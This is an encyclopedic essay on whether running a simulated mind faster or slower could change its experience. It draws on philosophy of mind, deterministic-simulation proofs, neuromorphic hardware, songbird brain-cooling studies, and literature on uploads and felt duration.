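# Invariance arguments that a digital mind's execution speed cannot change what it experiences

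## What the argument claims and the terms it uses

If a computer could run a mind, its operators could run the same mind at different speeds. Suppose a simulated person, alone in a simulated room, has a headache that lasts ten minutes by the clock on the simulated wall. The operators first run the program at ordinary speed, so ten minutes also pass on their own clock. They then run it again from the same starting point on hardware a thousand times faster, and the headache is over in 0.6 seconds on their clock. It is not obvious whether the difference in speed would change what the person experiences.

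Many people who have considered cases like this one think the headache is the same in both runs, because the program passes through the same internal states in the same order. The person has the same thoughts, groans at the same moment by the clock on the wall, and sees the same time on it when the pain stops. Nothing in the room reveals the speed, so it seems that the speed cannot affect what the headache is like. In an invariance argument like this one, the premises are that certain things stay constant while the speed changes, and the conclusion is that the experience stays constant too.

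### The simulated person and the closed room

Here, a simulation of a mind is a program that reproduces step by step the processes on which a mind depends. A program that only imitates a person's conversation would not qualify. The usual example is an upload, a program that copies the workings of a particular brain. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom and Yudkowsky 2011) describes one way this hypothetical technology might work. Technicians scan a brain finely enough to capture its neurons and their connections, combine the resulting map with a theory of how each type of neuron and synapse behaves, and run the result on a computer. In the ideal case that Chalmers (2014) considers in *Mind Uploading*, every neuron has a computational counterpart that duplicates its input and output perfectly. The person with the headache could be an upload or someone whom programmers invented.

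Chalmers divides views on whether a program that simulates a person could be conscious into two camps. Biological theorists hold that only a biological system can be conscious. Functionalists hold that consciousness depends on functional organization, meaning the pattern of causal dependence among a system's parts, whatever the parts are made of. Chalmers favours the functionalists, though he grants that nobody knows how neurons produce experience or how silicon could. The speed argument assumes that a simulation can be conscious, and that the simulated person really does have a headache when the program runs at ordinary speed. This assumption doesn't settle whether running the program at another speed would change the experience or eliminate it.

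Execution speed is the number of steps of a computation that the hardware carries out per second of clock time. Clock time, which philosophers also call objective duration, is the time an ordinary clock beside the hardware measures. Suppose the computer carries out ten thousand steps a second at ordinary speed. The ten-minute headache then takes six million steps. The faster hardware carries out ten million steps a second, so it needs 0.6 seconds for the same number. The state sequence of a run is the ordered list of complete internal states the computer passes through, and for the headache this list has about six million entries. The list gives the order of the states but not how long the machine stayed in each one.

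The example also depends on the room's isolation. In a closed run, the mind and its simulated surroundings receive nothing from outside, including readings of an outside clock. A forum post, *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness*, models such a run by placing a mind and its environment together in a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which a simple rule sets each cell's next value from the present values around it. The complete state of person and room is a three-dimensional array of numbers, and the grid has no channels for input or output. If the computer cannot keep up with real time, the surroundings slow down along with the mind, and according to the post, "this makes no difference" from the mind's perspective.

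A digital mind that can see outside its simulation can work out its own speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload that runs a thousand times faster than the original brain and watches the physical world through a video camera. While a dropped coffee mug falls, the upload finishes the morning newspaper and sends a few emails, since each second outside corresponds to about 17 minutes for the upload. The person with the headache can't make this comparison, because they have no camera and the clock on the wall is part of the program, so it speeds up with everything else in the room.

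### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the argument has five steps.

1. Both runs start from the same state and follow the same rules, and nothing from outside enters either of them. They therefore pass through the same state sequence, and each state brings about the next in the same way.
2. What the person believes, remembers and reports at any step depends only on the states up to and including that step.
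3. So the person has the same beliefs and memories, and makes the same reports, at every step of both runs. The person cannot notice which run is the fast one.
4. What the person experiences also depends only on which states occur, in what order, and on how each brings about the next.
5. So the person's experience is the same in both runs.

People who give the argument informally tend to leave out step 4, the order-only premise, which says that durations play no part in determining experience. They infer that the experience is the same from the fact that the person could never tell the difference. But step 3 is about beliefs, memories and reports, and step 5 is about how a headache feels, so the argument needs step 4 to connect them. Most of the philosophical difficulty lies in this premise.

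Philosophers would state the premise in terms of supervenience. A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. In chess, whether the final position is checkmate supervenes on the moves, because two games with exactly the same moves cannot differ in that respect. The game's duration does not, because two people can play the same forty moves in ten minutes at a table or over two years by post. Those who accept the order-only premise think that a headache is like the checkmate in being determined by the sequence alone, while those who reject it think that some feature of the headache may be more like the game's duration.

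### Three conclusions that are easy to run together

"It makes no difference to the person" can be read as at least three claims, some stronger than others.

The weakest claim, the no-noticing claim, is that a mind in a closed run cannot form any belief, memory or report that depends on its execution speed. Steps 1 to 3 are enough to establish it. They would hold even if the person in the fast run had a fainter headache, or none, so long as the program still produced the belief "my head hurts" at the right steps of the computation. Whether experience and belief could differ this much is seriously disputed, and the no-noticing claim does not settle it.

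The same-character claim is that execution speed does not affect what the experience is like. This includes the throbbing, the intensity, the way the pain comes and goes, and how drawn out the whole episode feels. The claim requires the order-only premise, or something close to it, in addition to everything the no-noticing claim requires.

The same-amount claim, which is stronger still, is that a faster run contains as much experience as a slower run of the same states. A person could agree that the two headaches are alike in every way the sufferer could feel, and still say that the slow run contains more pain because its pain lasts ten minutes of clock time rather than 0.6 seconds. To rule this out, a defender needs a view about how to measure the amount of experience, and none of the five steps supplies one. If clock time is the right measure, it takes a thousand fast headaches to equal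 the pain of one slow headache. If the right measure is how long the headache feels, and the same-character claim is true, one fast headache contains as much pain as one slow headache.

In *Welfare and Felt Duration*, Mogensen (2025) sets out a compact version of the argument in order to criticise it, using the life of a woman called Simone as his case. The argument begins, "The subject herself cannot tell the difference". The next step is that the experiences feel the same from the inside, and the conclusion is that, as far as experience goes, each run is equally good or bad for her. These steps shift from a claim about what she notices to one about the character of her experiences, and then to one about their amount.

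### How long a headache seems

Some of the confusion comes from the word "seems", which can refer to two kinds of duration. Mogensen separates judged duration, which is a belief about how much time has passed, from felt duration, which is how long an experience feels while it is happening. In his example, a woman who is in pain for six minutes, but believes throughout and ever afterwards that it was five, is no better off for her mistake. He also cites psychology experiments which suggest that the two are distinct in practice. For sounds of up to half a minute, people's reports of time passing quickly or slowly were unrelated to their estimates of how long the sound lasted. He admits that the evidence is limited, because psychologists have published very little on felt duration as such.

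The distinction matters for the headache because the argument reaches equal judged duration several steps before it reaches equal felt duration. If someone in the simulated room asked afterwards how long the pain lasted, the person with the headache would answer "ten minutes" in both runs. Step 3 guarantees that answer, but not that the ten minutes felt equally long. Equal felt duration is part of the same-character claim, which depends on the order-only premise.

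People normally get a sense of time racing or dragging from some departure from their usual state, but in the fast run everything in the room keeps its usual pace relative to everything else. The example therefore gives no reason to think the fast headache would feel hurried, and defenders of the argument are not committed to saying it would. Mogensen makes a similar point about brain emulations on fast hardware, that time will seem neither fast nor slow to a mind that perceives the world in its normal way. Asking the person whether time feels normal would also be a useless test, because they would answer yes at every speed.

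Bostrom and Yudkowsky formulate, but do not argue for, a principle that subjective duration is what counts morally. They distinguish "subjective time" from a subject's estimate of how fast time flows. A stimulant drug may make thoughts race, they write, but the basic computations in the brain probably run at about their usual speed, so the drug distorts the perception of time without changing the subjective rate. In their usage, the subjective rate depends on the speed of the underlying processing, so the fast headache lasts ten subjective minutes more or less by definition. The phrase is therefore not evidence that the headache feels ten minutes long.

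### From universal slowdown to clock speed

The idea behind the no-noticing claim is older than computers. In *The Relativity of Space*, Poincaré (1906) took an idea he credits to Delbœuf and imagined that everything in the universe grew a thousand times larger overnight, including his bed, his body and every measuring rod. He would wake up and notice nothing, because the rods would have grown in the same proportion as the things he measured with them. In *L'espace et le temps* (1912) he applied the same reasoning to time. If all phenomena and all clocks slowed down together, nobody could tell. The slowdown could follow any pattern, as long as it was the same for all of them.

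Poincaré's overnight growth plainly resembles the closed run, but his argument supports the modern one less than it might seem to. He concluded that nothing has really happened overnight, since size is only relative to other sizes. That conclusion doesn't carry over to the headache, because the operators' clock does not speed up with the program, and by that clock the two runs differ by a factor of a thousand. A closer match is another of his images, in which two universes are distorted copies of each other and their inhabitants cannot tell them apart as long as no window opens between them. In the closed run the window works in only one direction, so the operators can see into the simulated room but the person there cannot see the laboratory.

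Poincaré also limited his claim to time that clocks can measure. He set aside what followers of the philosopher Henri Bergson called duration, meaning time as a person lives through it, which they considered qualitative. His slowdown therefore supports the no-noticing claim, but he did not address whether a slower life would feel the same.

The idea returned a century later in discussions of uploads, whose speed an operator can choose. In October 2011 Tomasik opened a thread, *Sentience and clock speed*, on a forum for utilitarian ethics. He quoted Bostrom and Yudkowsky's passage on the fast upload and asked whether the rate of emotion might also vary between animal species. The following March another member, Pablo Stafforini, proposed that for hedonistic utilitarians, who hold that only pleasure and pain ultimately matter, the computation counts and not its speed. He wrote that a faster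 computer would pack the experience more densely into time but leave the quantity of pain the same. Tomasik agreed within hours, writing that if the algorithm for happiness takes 20 steps, those steps matter equally however quickly the machine runs them.

Neither of them mentioned noticing, or what the experience would be like. They went directly from the same computation to the same amount, and that step needs the most support. A member who posted as DanielLC gave the thread's one argument for it. According to special relativity, observers who move relative to one another can disagree about how much time separates two events, so a total of pain that depended on objective time would vary with the observer, while a total in subjective time would not. Mogensen, however, defines objective time as time on a clock that travels with the sufferer, which for a simulated person is a clock beside the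 hardware. The argument fails under that definition because all observers agree on that clock's reading.

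## Checking that a fast run and a slow run pass through the same states

Step 1 of the argument is that the slow run and the fast run of the headache pass through the same states in the same order. For a deterministic program, one in which each complete state has only one possible successor, this follows by induction. S(n) and T(n) are the states of the slow and fast runs after n steps, and F is the rule that turns each state into the next, so S(n+1) = F(S(n)) and T(n+1) = F(T(n)). The operators start both runs from the same state, so S(0) = T(0). If the runs agree at step n, both computers apply the same rule to the same state, so the runs also agree at step n+1. They therefore agree at all six million steps of the headache.

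Execution speed determines only when each state occurs, because it does not appear in F. On hardware that runs r steps a second, step n comes n/r seconds after the start. The three-millionth state, halfway through the headache, occurs after five minutes on the slow hardware and after 0.3 seconds on the fast hardware. The speed can also vary during a run. If the operators paused the program over a weekend between two steps, the next state would still be F of the last one.

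The proof requires a complete state, one that includes everything inside the computer that affects the next step, such as messages still travelling between processors. If the operators leave any of this out of their record, two states with identical records may have different successors.

The same reasoning gives the operators a way to find faults. If two runs differ, there is a first step where they differ, and they agreed at the step before it. The same rule applied to the same state gives the same next state, so either the rules differed or something missing from the recorded state affected the computer. To find that step, the operators can have a separate program compute a checksum (a short number derived from the whole state) after every step of each run, store the results outside the simulation, and compare the two lists. They should also confirm that the fast computer is running the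 program. *Some thought experiments on digital consciousness* imagines saving every frame of a simulated mind and then loading the frames back in order. Such a recording would pass the checksum test, although no frame in it produces the next one.

### A toy machine with its own clock

A small machine that holds three numbers shows why a clock inside the program doesn't help tell a fast run from a slow one. The first number, x, starts at 2, and at each step the machine replaces it with the remainder when 3x + 1 is divided by 7. The second is a counter that starts at 0 and goes up by one each step, which serves as an internal clock. The third is a memory, and whenever x becomes 6, the machine copies the counter's new value into it.

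| Step | x | Counter | Memory | Clock time at 1 step per second | Clock time at 1,000 steps per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | empty | 0 s | 0 ms |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | empty | 1 s | 1 ms |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | empty | 2 s | 2 ms |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | empty | 3 s | 3 ms |
| 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 4 s | 4 ms |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 s | 5 ms |
| 6 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 s | 6 ms |

Only the last two columns differ, and neither records anything inside the machine. Suppose that at step 6 the machine subtracts the value in its memory from its counter and prints how long ago x was 6. It prints "two ticks ago" at both speeds. If it were programmed to print "two seconds ago" instead, it would print that at both speeds too. By the laboratory clock, that sentence would be true on the slow machine and false on the fast one, but nothing inside the fast machine would indicate the error.

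The same argument shows that a program of any size cannot detect how fast it is running if its beliefs, memories and reports depend only on its states so far. The simulated person with the headache could count heartbeats against the clock on the wall or time a dropped cup, but each test compares one part of the program with another, so the result is the same at every speed.

### The same result for a brain

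A brain does not obviously move in steps. Neuroscientists usually describe it with differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes. Let x stand for the whole list of quantities that describe a brain at a moment, such as the voltage of every neuron, and suppose that they obey dx/dt = f(x). Given a solution x(t), define a second history y(t) = x(kt). With k = 1,000, y reaches after one second the state that x reaches after a thousand seconds. By the chain rule,

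dy/dt = k f(x(kt)) = k f(y).

So y obeys the original equation with every rate multiplied by k. If f is smooth enough that each starting state has only one future, a brain with all its rates multiplied by k must follow y. It passes through the same states as the original brain, in the same order, k times faster. The factor k can vary over time, as long as it is the same for every process at each moment, a condition Poincaré put on his universal slowdown.

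The result depends on k multiplying everything, and it is easy to leave something out. Suppose a nerve signal reaches a neuron by two routes, one of which takes 5 milliseconds longer than the other. Each arrival raises the neuron's voltage by 6 millivolts, and the neuron fires if its voltage climbs 10 millivolts above its resting level. Between arrivals the extra voltage leaks away with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, so about 37 percent of it is left after 20 milliseconds. After 5 milliseconds about 78 percent is left, or 4.7 millivolts. The second arrival raises this to 10.7 millivolts, and the neuron fires.

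Suppose a technician who wants to double the brain's speed halves the time constant to 10 milliseconds but leaves the delay at 5, so the ratio of time constant to delay drops from 4 to 2. Only 61 percent of the first 6 millivolts remains when the second signal arrives, the voltage peaks at 9.6 millivolts, and the neuron does not fire. The neurons that should have received its spike don't receive it, and the two histories can diverge further. If the technician also halves the delay to 2.5 milliseconds, the ratio returns to 4 and the neuron fires as it did before, in half the time. The proof covers delays like this one as long as the brain's state includes the signals still in transit and the technician divides every delay by k.

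### What can make the runs differ

Even with no outside input, a real program can pass through different states when the operators move it to faster hardware. In that case the operators have changed something besides the speed, so the invariance argument no longer applies to the two runs. The mismatch does not show that speed affects experience.

Randomness is the simplest cause of a difference between the runs. Many brain simulations use random numbers, for instance to decide when an input neuron fires. These numbers normally come from a deterministic formula that starts from a value called the seed. If the operators fix the seed, the formula is just another part of the program and the induction still holds. If they don't, the software may take a seed from the computer's clock or from electrical noise, and the runs can diverge at the first random number. The operators can test for this by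 running the program twice at the same speed. If those two runs differ, something other than speed is the cause.

Fixing the seed is not always enough. *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (2025) describes a rewrite of the code that builds a simulated network across many graphics chips. The new code used its random numbers differently, so the same seed produced a different network, and the researchers could compare the activity of the old and new versions only statistically. Operators who rebuilt the simulated person from a seed on new hardware might therefore end up with a brain with different connections. They would do better to copy the finished starting state.

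A large simulation also divides its work among many processors. If two of them write to the same place in memory, the result may depend on which one writes first. Programmers call this a race condition, and faster hardware can change which processor writes first. Schöfmann, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Flexible Spiking Network Simulations on Massively Distributed On-Chip Memory Accelerators*, had to prevent such races in a brain simulation spread over 5,888 processor cores. They gave each thread its own fixed block of neurons to update, so that no two threads would write to the same neuron's input, and the chips they used make the cores wait for one another after each operation. To check for remaining races, operators can insert random delays into individual threads and see whether the checksums change.

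Rounding can make two runs pass through different states even if each run is exactly repeatable. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. For example, a machine that keeps three digits rounds 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. In a simulated brain, a difference in the last digit can determine whether a neuron reaches its threshold.

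*Parallelized Hierarchical Connectome* (2026) compares runs of one spiking network, a network whose units send brief pulses as neurons do, on four kinds of processor. Two processors that handle one number at a time gave identical predictions on every test sample. A graphics chip and a processor that handles several numbers at once each gave different predictions from those two on less than half a percent of samples, mainly where two answers were almost tied. Each of these chips was deterministic, giving the same results every time it ran with the same seed. But they rounded differently, so they were applying slightly different rules, and the induction needs both runs to follow the same rule. Even the two processors that agreed may have passed through different internal states, because the comparison covered only the network's final choices, and small internal differences can disappear when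 a network picks its highest-scoring answer.

Operators can speed up part of the mind and leave the rest unchanged, for example by forgetting to shorten a delay. They can check for this by listing every time constant and delay in both versions and dividing each slow value by the matching fast one. If the ratios differ, the fast version is a different system. Digital simulations usually pass this check easily, but analog chips and living brains often fail it.

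### How fast simulations run, and how closely they match

Researchers who simulate brain tissue measure speed by the real-time factor, which Senk, Kurth and colleagues (2025) define in *Constructive community race* as the clock time a simulation takes divided by the biological time it covers. A factor of 0.1 therefore means ten times faster than real time. Their review tracks how fast researchers have simulated a model of the circuit under one square millimetre of cortex. When the model's creators proposed it in 2014, one second of its activity took several minutes to compute. Schöfmann and colleagues now run it, with 77,169 neurons and about 300 million synapses, 22.7 times faster than real time, a record for this model.

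This kind of speed-up scales all the model's durations together because the program measures them in steps. Each step advances the model by 0.1 milliseconds of biological time, so a delay of 2 milliseconds is 20 steps, however long the hardware takes to run them. Senk and colleagues point out that a simulation running a hundred times faster than real time would have only about a microsecond for each step, while a message between computers takes about 0.5 microseconds on a modern link and 5 on an older one. On the older link, the processors would have to wait for messages, so the simulation would run slower than intended but still pass through the same states.

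That is how such programs work, but the published checks do not confirm it state by state. Schöfmann and colleagues compared their output with an established simulator's using statistics such as how often each group of neurons fires and how strongly their firing is correlated. Agreement on these statistics is much weaker than a matching sequence of states. Senk and colleagues describe a study in which researchers replaced each synapse's strength with the average for its group and got the same correlation measures. Statistical agreement is usually enough for a neuroscientist, but in the headache example it would leave open whether the fast run contains the same thoughts.

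A simulation of a fruit fly's brain shows how speeding up a run can change the computation. *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2* (Wang, Theilman and colleagues, 2025) describes running a model of about 140,000 neurons on Intel's Loihi 2 chips, which are designed for spiking networks. One second of the fly's activity took 4.4 seconds in a conventional simulator and 54 milliseconds on the chips. The team cut this to 12 milliseconds by using steps of 1 millisecond instead of 0.1. But in the original model, signals take 1.8 milliseconds to pass between neurons, and a neuron cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds after it fires. With the longer steps, the team had to round both durations to 2 milliseconds. The gain in speed therefore came partly from changing the model. The faster version also has only a tenth as many states, so they cannot be matched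 one to one with the original's.

The chips also required smaller changes. Wang and colleagues had to cap the strength of about 1,100 connections, or 0.007 percent of the total, which visibly raised the average firing rates of some neurons. The random inputs also differed from run to run, so the team compared firing rates averaged over ten trials instead of matching individual spikes.

In the BrainScaleS-2 system, built around a chip from Heidelberg University, each neuron is an analog circuit whose voltage directly follows a neuron's equation, so a run has no steps to count. A time constant in such a circuit is a capacitance divided by a conductance, and making that ratio 1,000 times smaller makes the circuit run 1,000 times faster. *Amortized Inference of Neuron Parameters on Analog Neuromorphic Hardware* (2026) gives the equations and uses a speed of 1,000 times biology, at which a 20-millisecond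 time constant becomes 20 microseconds. The circuit physically implements the rule dy/dt = k f(y), but only if the engineers rescale every part of it by the same factor.

When engineers slow the neuron circuits, the time a spike takes to travel between chips stays the same. Ilmberger and Schemmel (2025), in *The BrainScaleS-2 multi-chip system*, linked several of these chips and found that the trip takes between 0.9 and 1.3 microseconds. At 1,000 times biological speed, a 1.3-microsecond trip corresponds to 1.3 milliseconds of model time, and at 500 times it corresponds to 0.65 milliseconds. The ratio of a 20-millisecond time constant to the delay therefore rises from about 15 to about 31, and neurons that depend on the timing of two signals may fire at one speed and not at the other. A digital simulator would pause the neurons until the late message arrived, but an analog circuit keeps changing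 while the spike travels, so the fixed delay alters the sequence of states.

These teams' results are relevant only to step 1 and to the engineering needed to make it true. None of the teams was testing whether a simulation has experiences.

### Slowing part of a living brain

Biologists can slow a piece of a living brain by cooling it. Long and Fee (2008) did this to zebra finches in *Using temperature to analyse temporal dynamics in the songbird motor pathway*, placing a small electric cooler over HVC, a forebrain area involved in song. In all ten birds, the song motif, a phrase that normally lasts half a second to a second, lengthened by 16.9 to 44.9 percent. The syllables, the silences between them and the fine structure inside each syllable all stretched. Cooling RA, the area that passes HVC's signals on towards the muscles, had no detectable effect on timing once Long and Fee accounted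 for the slight cooling of HVC. *A Hierarchical Neuronal Model for Generation and Online Recognition of Birdsongs* reproduces this pattern in a computer model, where lowering HVC's rate slows the song and lowering RA's does not.

Cooling slowed the finch very unevenly, so the proof that a mind cannot notice its own speed does not cover this bird. If every process in the bird had slowed by 40 percent, the pitch of its song would have dropped, as in a recording played too slowly, but the syllables sounded almost the same. The silences also stretched slightly more than the syllables did. And since most of the brain stayed near its normal temperature, the slowed song lagged behind the bird's other processes. Long and Fee did not measure whether the bird noticed anything or whether time felt different to it.

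Changing the temperature of the whole brain comes closer to uniform scaling. Aronov and Fee (2012), in *Natural Changes in Brain Temperature Underlie Variations in Song Tempo*, found that the brains of male finches warmed throughout when a female appeared, and that this warming largely explained why the males sang faster to her than they did alone. But temperature changes the speed of different processes by different factors. In Long and Fee's experiments, song slowed by about 3 percent for each degree of cooling in HVC, while cooling RA by ten degrees reduced the steady background firing of its neurons to two fifths of the normal rate.

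In canaries, slowing the brain area HVC too far changes the song's structure as well as its speed. *Temperature Induced Syllable Breaking Unveils Nonlinearly Interacting Timescales in Birdsong Motor Pathway* (Goldin, Alonso and colleagues, 2013) reports the effects of cooling HVC in seven males. Syllables stretched with up to about five degrees of cooling. Beyond that, many broke into shorter ones in four of the birds. The other three were not cooled that far. In one bird, a 98-millisecond syllable stretched to 112 milliseconds and then, with more cooling, broke into separate syllables of 68 milliseconds.

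Goldin and colleagues had predicted the break from a model in which HVC sends a regular beat to the circuits that control breathing. At 20 beats a second, the breathing circuits complete one cycle for every two beats, or 10 a second. When the beat slows to 14 a second, they switch to one cycle per beat, or 14 a second, so slowing HVC makes the breathing rhythm faster. They switch because the beat has slowed relative to the breathing circuits' natural pace. If those circuits had slowed by the same factor as HVC, the equations would have given the original pattern, stretched out in time.

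## Checking whether the mind is cut off from the outside world

The proof that a fast run and a slow run pass through the same states assumes that neither run receives input from outside. Suppose the operators put a telephone in the simulated room, and the person with the headache calls a friend in the laboratory to ask how long such headaches usually last. The friend thinks for two seconds before answering. On the ordinary hardware those two seconds take 20,000 steps, and the person hears a short silence. On the fast hardware they take 20 million steps, which is about 33 minutes of thought at the ordinary speed. The whole headache takes only six million steps, so in the fast run it ends before the friend answers.

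The invariance argument does not cover an open run, which is one that receives something from outside. Each state then depends on an input as well as the previous state, so S(n+1) = F(S(n), I(n)), where I(n) is whatever arrives at step n. That input depends on the laboratory clock, because step n comes n/r seconds after the start. If the line is open from the beginning, at step 10,000 the slow run receives the sound from one second into the call, and the fast run receives the sound from one millisecond in. Unless the program ignores the sound, the two runs soon have different states, and the induction fails at the first difference.

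A camera would also let the mind detect its speed, as it does for Bostrom and Yudkowsky's fast upload. A blink that takes a fifth of a second in the laboratory would last more than three minutes by the simulated wall clock.

Some signals don't reveal the execution speed to the person. Suppose someone in the laboratory knocks once on the simulated door, 0.3 seconds after the start. The knock comes as the headache begins in the slow run and halfway through the headache in the fast run. The person's memories therefore depend on the speed, which is enough to defeat the proof, but the person can't work out the speed from them without knowing when to expect the knock. Two knocks would reveal the speed if the person knew they were a tenth of a second apart in the laboratory, because the simulated wall clock would show a gap of a tenth of a second in the slow run and 100 seconds in the fast one.

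A run stays closed if signals only leave the simulated room, as when operators watch the headache on a screen. If an operator sees the person wince and adds an aspirin to the simulated cupboard five seconds later by the operator's clock, the run is open. The aspirin arrives early in the headache in a slow run, but after the pain has stopped in a fast one.

### How to close the run again

One remedy is to speed up the surroundings along with the mind. In his paper on uploading, Chalmers allows an upload's artificial eyes, ears and limbs to connect to either a physical environment or a virtual one. If the friend is also part of the program, the friend's pause takes 20,000 steps at every speed, so the telephone no longer makes a difference.

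The operators could also use a recording. They run the slow version with the real friend on the line, note which sound arrives at which step, and play the same sounds into the fast version at the same steps. The recorded answers fit the conversation because the person in the fast run has received the same inputs so far and therefore asks the same questions at the same steps. The recording is then part of what both runs contain from the start.

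The difference in speed is harder to hide when the simulated person talks to a live friend outside. The software could freeze the simulated room after each question, wait for the friend's reply, and deliver it after a fixed number of steps. It would also have to slow the simulated person's voice down so that the friend could understand it. This hides the delays, but the fast run loses most of its speed during the call because it has to wait for someone who thinks at the ordinary rate. The friend may still mention the date, or remark that the last call ended less than a second ago, so the software has to filter the content of messages as well as control their timing.

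An outside clock can also be inside the computer that runs the simulation. If the program that draws the simulated wall clock reads the time from the operating system, the clock will run at laboratory speed, and the person will see it almost stop when the operators switch to the faster hardware. The operators can check for all of these leaks by logging every input with its step number and comparing the logs of the two runs. If the logs match, the proof applies as though both runs were closed.

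### Fast uploads that work with other people

Most writing about fast uploads is about what such minds could accomplish, so it concerns open runs. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) describes an economy of brain emulations, or ems, most of which run much faster than humans. The typical em is a kilo-em, which runs at a thousand times human speed, like the fast run of the headache.

Hanson estimates how fast an em could run by comparing neurons with electronics. In the chapter *Scales*, he says signals travel along human nerve fibres at 0.5 to 120 metres a second. Signals on a circuit board travel at about half the speed of light, between one million and 300 million times faster. Neurons usually need at least 20 milliseconds to react, whereas the fastest circuits switch in about one and a half trillionths of a second, roughly ten billion times faster. If software could work out whether a neuron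 fires in 10,000 of these switching cycles, an em could run about a million times faster than a human brain. This estimate of what hardware might allow includes a guess about the software and assumes cheap energy and cooling. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, Hanson adds that doubling an em's speed should roughly double its cost over most of this range.

Ems have many ways of telling how fast they are running. The simplest is to look at the speed controls in their usual view of the world. They also notice that the physical world seems slow. An hour's journey across a city takes a kilo-em nearly six weeks of its own time. Hanson gives a kilo-em a physical body about a millimetre tall, so that its limbs suit its faster mind, and says that gravity seems weaker to it. This is correct, because a creature a thousand times smaller and a thousand times faster would see objects fall with a thousandth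 of the usual acceleration, measured in its own body lengths and subjective seconds.

Moving everyone into virtual reality does not completely solve this. Hanson calculates that kilo-ems must be within 15 kilometres of one another to meet comfortably. Light takes about 50 microseconds to travel that far, so a question and its answer take at least 100 microseconds to travel both ways, which is a tenth of a second to a kilo-em. A reply from a friend 300 kilometres away would take at least two seconds of the kilo-em's time. The virtual room and both minds have sped up, but the signals between them have not, so a kilo-em that knew the distance could estimate its speed from the delay. The run is closed only if the software waits for late signals, as a digital brain simulator does, or if both minds and the room are close enough together that the delay doesn't affect any step.

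At the other extreme, an upload can run so slowly that the outside world appears to change very quickly. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports Hanson's estimate that the slowest ems would run at between a hundred-trillionth and a millionth of human speed, with a middle figure of a ten-billionth. An em running at that middle rate since the universe began would have experienced less than a year and a half of ordinary thought. If it could see the outside world, it would know that something was very unusual.

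Hanson also describes a case closer to the closed room, in which ems sometimes agree to enter simulations that they cannot tell from reality at the time. He is interested in how this affects their behaviour, since an em that suspects it is in a simulation has a reason to stay loyal and reliable. Such a simulation could also hide a change of speed if it supplied everything the em perceived and every clock it could consult.

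In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) sets out an argument for what he calls a speed explosion, in which artificial minds design faster processors and then run on them. Each doubling of speed takes two "subjective years" of work. On an outside calendar, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, and the one after that takes six months, so the total never exceeds four years. Chalmers notes that physics would stop the series at some point. He also treats speed and intelligence as independent, so running a mind faster, with no other relevant change, does not make it more intelligent.

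Like Bostrom and Yudkowsky's subjective time, these subjective years measure processing, so the argument would hold even if the designers felt nothing. The speed explosion also requires a run that is open to the outside world, because somebody has to build the new processors and move the designers onto them.

### Two viewers of the same film

Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, illustrates matching experiences at different speeds with two imaginary people, Quickly and Slowly, whose normal experience of time differs by a factor of two. A one-second flash seems to Slowly the way a two-second flash seems to Quickly. The names describe how fast the world seems to move, so Slowly is the one whose inner processes run faster. Lee suggests that each may correctly perceive how long the flash lasts relative to processes in their own brain, much as people may see how large a table is relative to their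 own body.

One of the two now watches a two-hour film, and the other watches a version sped up to last an hour. Lee says their experiences might match from moment to moment, so that one viewer's experience ten minutes into the short version is the same as the other's twenty minutes into the long one. By his own definition, the experiences match only if Slowly, who has the faster inner processes, watches the short version, so Lee must have slipped in giving it to Quickly.

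If both watched the two-hour version, the actors would seem to Slowly to move and speak at half speed. The experiences match only because the film speeds up by the same factor as the viewer. For the match to be complete, everything else Slowly perceives would have to speed up too, including the other people in the cinema and Slowly's own heartbeat, as happens automatically in the simulated room.

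Lee concludes that people do not feel the rate at which their experience flows. The rate compares experience with clock time, and two people can have matching experiences at every moment even if their rates differ. This is close to the same-character claim, but the film is not evidence for it, because Lee stipulates that the experiences match in order to show what would follow. Someone who thinks that speed affects how things feel would say that Slowly's hour in the cinema differs from Quickly's two hours in some way that neither of them could report.

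### Where the feeling of slow time comes from

People sometimes feel that time has slowed down, especially in accidents. *Time Slows Down during Accidents* (Arstila, 2012) and *Perceiving the Passing of Time* (Phillips, 2013) both attribute this feeling to a mismatch between the speed of a person's thoughts and the speed of the events they perceive.

Phillips starts from a puzzle about a rock climber who falls for one second and says afterwards that the fall seemed to take much longer, perhaps ten seconds. If an experience lasts as long as the event seems to last, as is natural to assume, the climber would have to go on experiencing the fall for nine seconds after hitting the ground. That is hard to believe, especially if the impact knocked the climber unconscious.

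His solution is that people perceive how long events last relative to one another and to the stream of thoughts, memories and images that accompanies perception, rather than in absolute terms. In a crisis this stream speeds up. The climber has unusually many thoughts during the fall, so the fall seems long, although the experience of it takes one second.

This also explains why survivors often say both that the world slowed down and that their minds sped up. If they perceived durations in absolute terms, one of these descriptions would be enough. Phillips suggests that people remember roughly how much thinking, and how much activity around them, normally fits into a second. Survivors naturally judge both that the world was slow, using the normal pace of thought as the standard, and that their thoughts were fast, using the normal pace of events.

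As evidence, Phillips cites interviews by Noyes and Kletti in the 1970s with people who had believed they were about to die. Of these, 78 percent said time had seemed to pass differently, almost always more slowly, and 68 percent said their thoughts had sped up. The figures fit his account, but they come from people describing frightening events afterwards, and nobody measured how fast they had been thinking.

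Arstila's version differs in how people become aware of the change. According to Mogensen, Phillips seems to think people are directly aware of their own thoughts, while Arstila thinks they notice their extra speed through what they can do, such as shifting attention or starting new actions more often than usual. In both versions, the feeling depends on how fast the mind runs relative to the world.

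In a closed run that ratio is the same at every execution speed, so the account predicts that the fast headache will not come with any feeling of slow or racing time. It predicts that the upload with a camera will have such a feeling, because its thoughts run faster relative to what it sees.

Lee thinks mental activity could make something feel long only if some timing mechanism in the brain measured the activity and used it as a clock. This disagreement doesn't matter for the closed run, because the mechanism would be part of the program, like the toy machine's counter.

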